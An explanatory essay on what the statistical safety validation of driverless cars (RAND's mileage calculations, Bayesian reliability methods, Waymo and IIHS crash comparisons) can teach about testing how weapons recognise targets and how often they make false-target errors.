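# What the safety validation of automated cars can teach the testing of weapon target recognition

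## What do a driverless car and a target-recognising weapon have in common?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver under stated conditions. Waymo, an American company that sells rides in such cars, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human behind the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. A target recogniser is the sensors and software used to determine whether an object a weapon detects is a permitted kind of target. The car and the weapon both sense their surroundings, label what they detect and act on the label, and in either case a wrong label can kill someone.

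Weapons with this ability have existed for decades. In the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and attack radar transmitters by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into) that reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator. Other weapons with similar software leave the decision to attack to a person. The head of the American company Anduril said in 2023 that its Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets, works this way.

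### Why researchers compare them

Road deaths are so rare per mile that proving a driverless car safe by driving alone would take billions of miles, so developers have had to look for other kinds of evidence. Much of what they learned is public, but very little of the corresponding military evidence is. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) gives this as the reason for studying cars to learn about weapons.

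Even basic facts about weapons in use can remain disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, but Just Security notes that the manufacturer denies this. The United States may start to keep better records. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

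A record of this kind already exists for cars. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires operators of automated driving systems to report their crashes, including those with only minor damage. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate, but not every company publishes this figure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers 736 crashes from several companies but gives rates only for Waymo, because the researchers had no mileage for the others.

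Car developers may also be able to learn from weapons testing. Anderson (2016) argued in *Challenges for the U.S. Military in Designing and Deploying Self-Driving Vehicles* that military lawyers and engineers had long experience of testing complex systems against legal requirements, and that civilian developers could learn from it.

### From sensor data to action

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides the work of an autonomous machine into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. These stages apply to a driverless car as well as a target-recognising weapon.

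1. *Observe.* Sensors turn light, heat or radio waves into digital measurements. A car typically combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A weapon may carry a camera, a radar or a receiver tuned to enemy transmitters.
2. *Orient.* Software groups the measurements into objects and gives each a label, usually with a score for how well the label fits. In a car the labels might be "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "parked lorry"; in a weapon, "tank", "truck" and "none of these". Target recognition belongs to this stage. A driverless car often has the help of a detailed stored map, so that its software can look for whatever has changed. Anderson pointed out that military vehicles in combat will not always have one.
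3. *Decide.* The car's software predicts where each labelled object will move and picks a path and a speed. The weapon's software compares the label with the permitted kinds of target and with limits on time and place, and then attacks, goes on searching or refers the matter to an operator.
4. *Act.* The car steers, brakes or accelerates. The weapon steers towards the object and strikes it.

A fault at one stage can grow as it passes through the others. A miscalibrated camera blurs an object, the system gives the object the wrong label, and the planning software then plans for the wrong thing, even if it has no faults of its own. The Department of Defense warns testers against testing components only with ideal inputs, because the whole system may fail even if each part works on its own.

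In a car, the harm from a wrong label depends on what the car does next. It may brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind, or it may fail to brake at all. A weapon is meant to do damage, so its software can record a strike on a wrongly labelled bus as a success. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), therefore defines an autonomous weapon accident by intention, as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm to people at a time or place that nobody intended.

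### False targets and missed targets

A *false target* occurs when the recogniser labels a civilian, protected or friendly person or object as a valid target, and a *missed target* occurs when it fails to label a valid target as one. For example, a tractor labelled "armoured vehicle" is a false target, and a tank left unlabelled because it is under camouflage netting is a missed target. Driverless cars make both kinds of error too. Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a car stops for an obstacle that does not exist, and cars that have driven into poles, gates and flooded roads.

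To measure these errors, testers show the recogniser a number of objects whose identity they know, and count. Radar engineers usually speak of "false alarms", and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work with imaging radar, gives the standard formula. In the terms used here:

false-target rate = false targets ÷ (false targets + non-targets correctly rejected)

missed-target rate = missed targets ÷ (missed targets + targets correctly labelled)

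The false-target rate is the share of *non-targets* in a test that the software mistakes for targets, so a test without non-targets cannot measure it. Published research often has this gap. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), the great majority of studies that use MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles, leave out its one decoy object. Their accuracy figures measure how well software tells one military vehicle from another, not how it would treat a tractor. The survey also reports that the backgrounds in MSTAR images resemble each other so closely that software can score well even when the vehicle is missing from the picture.

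Some researchers do test for false targets. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes recognisers trained on military vehicles from the same collection and then tested with additional "confuser" vehicles that were not in the training data. The correct response to a confuser is to reject it. The software rejects an object when the likelihood of every known class falls below a threshold.

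Choosing such a threshold means trading one error against the other. A stricter threshold makes the recogniser accept fewer tractors but miss more tanks. Engineers plot the results for many thresholds as a curve, the receiver operating characteristic, and pick a point on it. Other adjustments involve a similar trade-off. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a recogniser that searches runways for unexploded bombs. Filtering out short-lived detections removed some false alarms, but the system also found fewer of the bombs.

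The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American forces, requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that never fires would not meet this requirement, even though it would never attack a false target. The directive does not specify how low an acceptable level is.

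### Operating conditions, operational profile and scenario

An error rate means little without a description of the place and circumstances it applies to. A system's *operating conditions* are the stated range of settings in which it is meant to work. The driverless car industry calls them the "operational design domain". For a car, they might be the surface streets of one city, by day and night, but not in snow. For a weapon, they might be open desert in daylight, with armoured vehicles as the only permitted targets. The Department of Defense ties its approval of autonomous weapons to such descriptions. If the intended environment or set of targets changes substantially, the weapon may need a new senior review.

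The *operational profile* adds a probability distribution for how often each situation within those conditions occurs. Two taxi fleets may have permission to use the same streets but have different profiles, because one works at night outside crowded bars and the other works in the morning in quiet suburbs. Waymo's cars go where riders want to go, so when the company compares them with human drivers, it adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars do most of their driving.

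For a weapon, the profile can matter more than the quality of the recogniser. Suppose that a recogniser correctly labels 90 per cent of tanks and mislabels 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. In a desert battle with 50 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it will on average label 45 tanks correctly and produce half a false target, so about one in ninety of its "targets" is wrong. If the same recogniser meets 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles at the edge of a city, it will on average label 9 tanks correctly and produce 20 false targets, so more than two thirds of its "targets" are civilian. These figures are invented, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) observed that fighting increasingly takes place in cities, where civilians and combatants intermingle.

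A *scenario* is narrower than either of these. It is a described sequence of events, with actors and surroundings, that testers can run. In one road scenario, a school bus stops with its lights flashing, and a child runs out in front of it as the car approaches. In a battlefield scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the drones must either search for them one by one or give up.

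### Verification and validation

Engineers keep apart two questions that everyday speech runs together. *Verification* asks whether a system meets its specification. *Validation* asks whether the specified behaviour is good enough in use. (In machine learning, "validation data" has a separate meaning: examples held back during training in order to check and tune a model.)

A system can pass verification and fail validation. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm instructed not to touch any object on a list. The arm can obey perfectly and still smash an object that nobody thought to list. Likewise, a car may keep the specified distance from every cyclist, but that distance may prove too short on real streets, where cyclists swerve. A recogniser may meet a requirement to label 95 per cent of a stored set of images correctly. Validation must then establish whether 95 per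 cent is enough on a road where buses outnumber tanks, which more tests on the same images cannot do.

Validation is the harder task for both machines because someone must first define "good enough" for surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. The Department of Defense concedes that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test.

### The duty to distinguish

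For weapons, part of the answer comes from the law. Article 48 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia adds that the law prohibits any weapon that does not allow this distinction, and that the principle binds all states as customary law, whether or not they have signed the treaty.

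The duty does not specify a permitted error rate, but it makes the error rate hard to ignore. A soldier who looks through a gunsight can apply the duty at the moment of firing. When a weapon selects its own targets, its commander must apply the duty beforehand, by choosing the weapon, place and time. The commander has little basis for that choice without knowing how often the recogniser labels civilian vehicles as targets in that kind of place. Only tests can show the actual rate, because the manufacturer's specification states only what it should be.

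### How the two cases differ

The table sets out five differences that bear on testing.

| | Automated driving system | Target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | A mile driven | An encounter with an object that might be a target |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes per mile on comparable streets | No comparable public rate of soldiers' identification errors |
| Who shapes the environment | Road builders and other road users, who rarely want a crash | An enemy who hides, deceives and jams, as well as civilians |
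| Who sees the results | The operator, the regulator and, through crash reports, the public | Mostly the military and its contractors |
| Knowledge of the truth afterwards | Usually good: vehicles, sensor records and witnesses remain | Often poor: the strike may destroy the evidence, on ground the attacker cannot reach |

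## Why would proving a car safe by driving take billions of miles?

In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on American roads, or about one death for every 92 million miles. Deaths are so rare that a test fleet can drive a long way without one even if its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. Human drivers would have averaged 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the record provided almost no evidence about the cars' rate of fatal crashes.

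In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated how many miles a fleet of automated cars would have to drive to support different claims about its safety. The fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that it is 20 per cent lower than the human rate would take between 5 and 11 billion.

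### 275 million miles without a death

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile of driving. The car's reliability, R, is 1 − F, the probability that the mile passes without a death. If all miles carry the same risk and do not affect each other, the chance of two clean miles in a row is R × R, and the chance of n clean miles is R^n. (The unit need not be a mile. It could be a weapon's encounter with an object.)

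For a car as dangerous as the average human driver, the chance of a death in any one mile (F) is 0.0000000109, and the chance of no death in that mile (R) is 0.9999999891. Such a car has a 34 per cent chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so a record of 100 million miles without a death is weak evidence that a car is safer than the average human driver. The chance falls to 11 per cent at 200 million miles and 5 per cent at 275 million.

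Kalra and Paddock's formula turns this reasoning into a test:

C = 1 − R^n

C is the *confidence level*. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence must choose a distance so long that a car with reliability R would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death. Rearranging the formula gives that distance:

R^n = 1 − C

n × ln(R) = ln(1 − C)

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the power n into a multiplication. For C = 0.95, ln(1 − C) is −2.996. For the human death rate, ln(R) is −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

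When F is very small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence is close to 3 ÷ F. The fleet therefore has to drive, without a death, the distance over which human drivers average three deaths.

A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a car with a death rate at or above the human rate would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safe. The required distance drops to 64 million miles at 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, and rises to 422 million at 99 per cent.

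Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the same formula appears in an annex to ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard. They add that a car fails the test after a single hazardous event, and that testers may not then keep driving until the figures look better, because this would give a dangerous car extra chances to pass.

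Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail under this rule. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would fail about one time in four. If testers decide in advance to allow one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

### 8.8 billion miles to measure the rate

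Driving without a death only sets an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate, testers have to count deaths, and counts of rare events vary by chance. If a fleet averages four deaths over some distance, the actual count will typically differ from that average by about two, the square root of four, which is an error of 50%. If it averages 100 deaths, the count will typically differ by about 10, an error of 10%. The relative error therefore shrinks slowly as the number of deaths grows.

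Kalra and Paddock set the target at an error of no more than 20 per cent either way, with 95 per cent confidence. For x deaths, the margin of error is 1.96 × √x, because 95 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. As a share of the count, this is 1.96 ÷ √x. Setting it equal to 0.2 gives the number of deaths:

x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about 400 years. Halving the error to 10 per cent would quadruple the deaths needed to 384 and the miles to 35 billion. A safer car's death rate takes longer to measure because deaths occur less often. At half the human rate, 96 deaths would take nearly 18 billion miles.

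This is unacceptable as a plan for testing before release, whatever the size of the fleet, because 96 people would have to die to complete it.

### 5 to 11 billion miles to show an improvement

Suppose that a car really is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance at which the difference should become statistically significant as follows:

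n = λ × (1.645 ÷ (H − λ))²

H is the human death rate, λ is the automated car's death rate, and 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is for a difference in one direction only. The result is 4.97 billion miles, or about 225 years of driving for 100 cars.

Over that distance, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the cars 43. Testers can conclude that the cars are safer only if they count no more than about 43 deaths. Since 43 is also the cars' average, chance alone will push the count above it about half the time. The test's *power*, its probability of detecting a real improvement, is therefore only 50 per cent. Raising the power to 80 per cent means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842 in the formula, which increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles, or more than 500 years of driving.

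The required mileage depends heavily on the size of the improvement, because the formula squares the difference between the two rates. Showing a 5 per cent improvement with the same confidence and power would take 215 billion miles. Showing that a car halved the death rate would take about 1.1 billion, although the formula's approximation is rough in this case because only about six deaths would be expected.

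### Why injuries and ordinary crashes need fewer miles

In all these calculations, the distance shrinks in proportion as the event becomes more common. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Reported injuries were thus about 70 times as common as deaths, and the distances are about 70 times shorter. Kalra and Paddock give these results, all at 95 per cent confidence:

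| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human rate, with 80 per cent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's driverless fleet has since driven farther than every distance in the injury and crash columns. A lower injury rate is encouraging, but it does not prove a lower death rate, because a car might avoid most low-speed collisions and still handle some rare, high-speed situation badly.

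Uneven reporting also distorts the comparison between automated cars and human drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes in human driving go unreported, whereas companies that run automated driving systems must report even minor damage. Without a correction, human drivers appear safer than they are.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The formulas treat every mile as equally risky. Risk varies on real roads, but an average rate is still useful if the test miles have the same mix of conditions, or operational profile, as later use. A fleet that tests in dry suburbs and then carries passengers through snow does not meet this requirement, however many miles it has driven.

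The miles must also be independent. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this requires that two events never happen at once and that one event doesn't change the probability of another. A crash that kills two people breaks the first condition if testers count deaths instead of fatal crashes. Shared software is a bigger worry, because if every car in a fleet has the same error in its map of a junction, many can make the same mistake on the same day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses this kind of problem with a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed.

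Developers also change the software. Koopman (2025) writes on the safety of automated vehicles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, he pointed out that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. On the strictest reading, the count of clean miles restarts at zero after each update.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found that forecasts extrapolated from a trend of improvement are useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. Their paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 51 months of Waymo data on "disengagements", occasions when a human test driver took over. The latest software change may have broken the trend, and nobody would know until the next failure.

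Finally, Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, though they concede that it is neither. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also fell from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. In the first half of 2026 it was 1.02, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

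These shifts matter little for the failure-free test, which requires 252 million miles at the 2024 rate and 294 million at the rate for early 2026. They matter much more for claims of improvement, since a car 20 per cent safer than the drivers of 2024 is only 13 per cent safer than those of 2025. The choice of comparison group has a similar effect. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one, for example by comparing their cars' driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk conditions.

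Most of these complications increase the miles needed. In the same discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Strigini (2025) agreed that the assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation, because evidence that is too weak to support a claim under ideal conditions will also be too weak under real ones.

### Earlier results from aircraft software

Strigini had met the problem long before driverless cars. Requirements for airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether anyone could show that software met such a standard. They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief, the *prior*, and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability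 that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so the observer must watch a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving a 50:50 chance to another billion. The same formula works for distance. If a fleet has just driven 275 million miles without a death, this observer would give it an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. For a 95 per cent chance, the distance falls to 14.5 million miles.

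Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years.

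They also checked whether finding and fixing faults could shorten the process. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one bug was removed to less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones are the hardest to find by testing.

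The problem is less extreme for cars. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate works out to about 270 deaths per billion hours, compared with the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Car companies can also run thousands of copies at once, all day. A very large fleet could therefore drive enough to test whether automated cars match the human death rate, though a small test fleet could not.

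Littlewood and Strigini found that most of the other evidence that might fill the gap supported only modest claims. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should still give the next system a one in twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible test can justify very high confidence in a system only if confidence was already very high before the test.

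### Starting with partial knowledge

Before a company puts a car on the road, it will have run simulations, and it may have built a simple backup system, separate from the main software, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Bayesian inference can take account of this evidence of safety, but it normally requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible death rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when a test produces few deaths or none, the details they had to invent can determine the result.

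*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this because engineers state only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors compatible with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied it to RAND's figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

In the main example, the engineers are 90 per cent sure that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They don't specify how the remaining 10 per cent is distributed. After a clean test, the least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent on a car exactly 100 times safer and the 10 per cent on a car barely worse than human drivers, because a more dangerous car would have been more likely to fail the test.

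The rest is a matter of odds. The engineers start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car, and 95 per cent confidence corresponds to 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. Every clean mile raises them slightly, because the worse car was more likely to have had a death by then. With p as the human death rate per mile and ε as the engineers' target:

n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

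This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. If the engineers begin with only 10 per cent confidence, the odds have to rise 171-fold and the distance becomes 476 million miles. The whole saving comes from the initial belief. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues said that justifying a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars was an unsolved problem.

### What happens after a death

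Once deaths have occurred, the method requires far more miles than RAND's. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a fleet with 43 deaths, the number expected in RAND's 5-billion-mile example, must have driven 79 billion miles to support the claim of a 20 per cent improvement. They describe this as 10 to 20 times more than other methods require.

The reason is that the engineers' "at least 100 times safer" also covers cars that are millions of times safer. The example's only limit is a floor of one death per million billion miles, which allows for disasters such as a burst tyre on a motorway. The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent at the dangerous end of the permitted range after a clean test, but at the floor after a death. A car that safe would almost never have one fatal crash, let alone 43. The deaths therefore count overwhelmingly against it and in favour of the only alternative,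 a car slightly worse than the claim. It takes 79 billion miles to outweigh the deaths. By then the fleet's actual record would be 20 times better than that of human drivers, but the engineers could claim an improvement of only 20 per cent.

Under the same formula, a single death raises the mileage needed to show that a car matches human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The corresponding RAND-style test, planned in advance to tolerate one death, needs 435 million miles.

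Zhao and colleagues argue that this severity serves public safety because it keeps hidden optimism out of the prior. Even so, the figure of 79 billion miles depends heavily on the floor. If the engineers could justify a floor of one death per trillion miles, the same formula would give about 45 billion. The figure is better read as a warning about vague prior beliefs than as a distance any fleet must drive.

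The method can also handle software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no less safe, they need another 19 million clean miles with it. If they are only 80 per cent sure, they need 170 million, more than the old version needed, because they were more confident that the old version met its target than they are that the new one is no worse.

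The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or miss a real danger, much as a target recogniser can report a false target or miss a real one. It compares assessors who know which kind of error occurred with assessors who know only that an error occurred.

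Under one set of starting beliefs, an assessor who knows an error's type loses all confidence in the monitor after a single error, and no amount of error-free operation restores it. This is because those beliefs allow that a good monitor practically never makes that type of error. An assessor whose log omits the type can regain confidence after a finite number of correct decisions, so the missing detail makes the monitor look better than the full facts would justify.

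### What the argument rules out

The RAND calculation shows that a developer cannot use the record of a small test fleet alone to prove, before release, that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do.

Much of the criticism concerns the small fleet that Kalra and Paddock assumed. It had 100 cars, which was more than any company was known to have at the time. In the RAND commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. In the 2025 mailing list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

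The arithmetic is right, but Strigini replied that it doesn't address Kalra and Paddock's question, which was what would justify letting the cars operate on a mass scale. A fleet of 100,000 cars would already have that permission, and its passengers and everyone else on the road would be taking part in the test. Strigini compared this with aviation, where statistics show that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but it is hard for the regulator to tell, before a new type enters service, whether it will be an exception.

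Test driving is still useful, and the calculation does not show that driverless cars are dangerous. Driving can expose a bad car fairly quickly. A car with ten times the human death rate has a 95 per cent chance of at least one death within 27.5 million miles. Driving can also provide good evidence about injuries and crashes before it can settle the death rate.

Kalra and Paddock recommended gathering other evidence through simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes, and adopting regulations that change as evidence comes in. They doubted that even these measures could establish safety before release. Betschinske and colleagues later reviewed ten ways of reducing the miles required and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

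A company can also release its cars in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a clean record at each stage supports a cautious prediction about the next. The company expands the fleet only as confidence grows, so few people are exposed while there is little evidence that the cars are safe.

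## What have the miles driven since then shown?

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, then added Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had covered less than 1 million driverless miles by the end of 2022, about 50 million by the end of 2024 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That distance is enough to show that the cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, but not yet enough to show that they have fewer fatal crashes.

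### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers. The counts below follow from its published percentages and include every crash in which another road user or object made contact with a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
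|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag release in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals here reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count, which is a far larger source of random error than the benchmark. They assume the benchmark is exact, so they do not account for any error in it.

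The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or released an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind.

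Most of Waymo's own mistakes in that review involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a car that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash is not counted in the company's comparison. The human benchmark has the same gap, because police records do not list a car that causes a crash without being part of it.

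### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the service runs. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

They then allow for crashes that drivers never reported. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 reported crashes represent about 100 actual ones, and the correction raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. The company doesn't correct for unreported crashes when it compares airbag releases or serious injuries, so the human rates for these may be too low.

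Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. It does not adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

The crash rates being compared must also use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human drivers. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's count with human *crashes* per mile makes its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

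The benchmark for human driving includes drunk and distracted drivers, so an automated car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a local rate for sober drivers, since nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### The insurance institute's count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the IIHS accounted for unreported crashes by removing from the driverless total any crash that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, rather than by adding unreported crashes to the human total.

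They began with 1,692 federal crash reports from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event was too minor to count as a crash, such as a parking gate touching a car. Two more had too little detail to judge.

For the remaining 736, the researchers used the company's written account to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, and usually as unreported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They did not rely on repair costs, because a light knock can ruin an expensive sensor. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

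They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They treated every "maybe" as a "yes" to avoid biasing the result in favour of the driverless cars. The method is subjective, but the federal reports allowed a rough check. Police involvement appeared in the reports for 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the "no" cases.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes while driving with nobody at the wheel. The table compares them with human drivers' police-reported crashes and excludes freeways.

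| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

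The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 per cent. The Austin result is almost uninformative by itself because it depends on so few crashes. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 crashes over that distance and Waymo had two. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

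The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and weights it towards the dense streets where its cars drive. The IIHS figure has neither adjustment and covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's benchmark and 76 per cent fewer on the IIHS one.

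Even a deliberately harsh comparison, of all Waymo's reported injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) with the lower IIHS benchmark for the four areas together (1.49), puts Waymo's rate 55 per cent lower. The evidence that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

### Fatal crashes

At the rate used in the RAND calculation, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in crashes that killed about three people over 271.3 million miles. At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over that distance.

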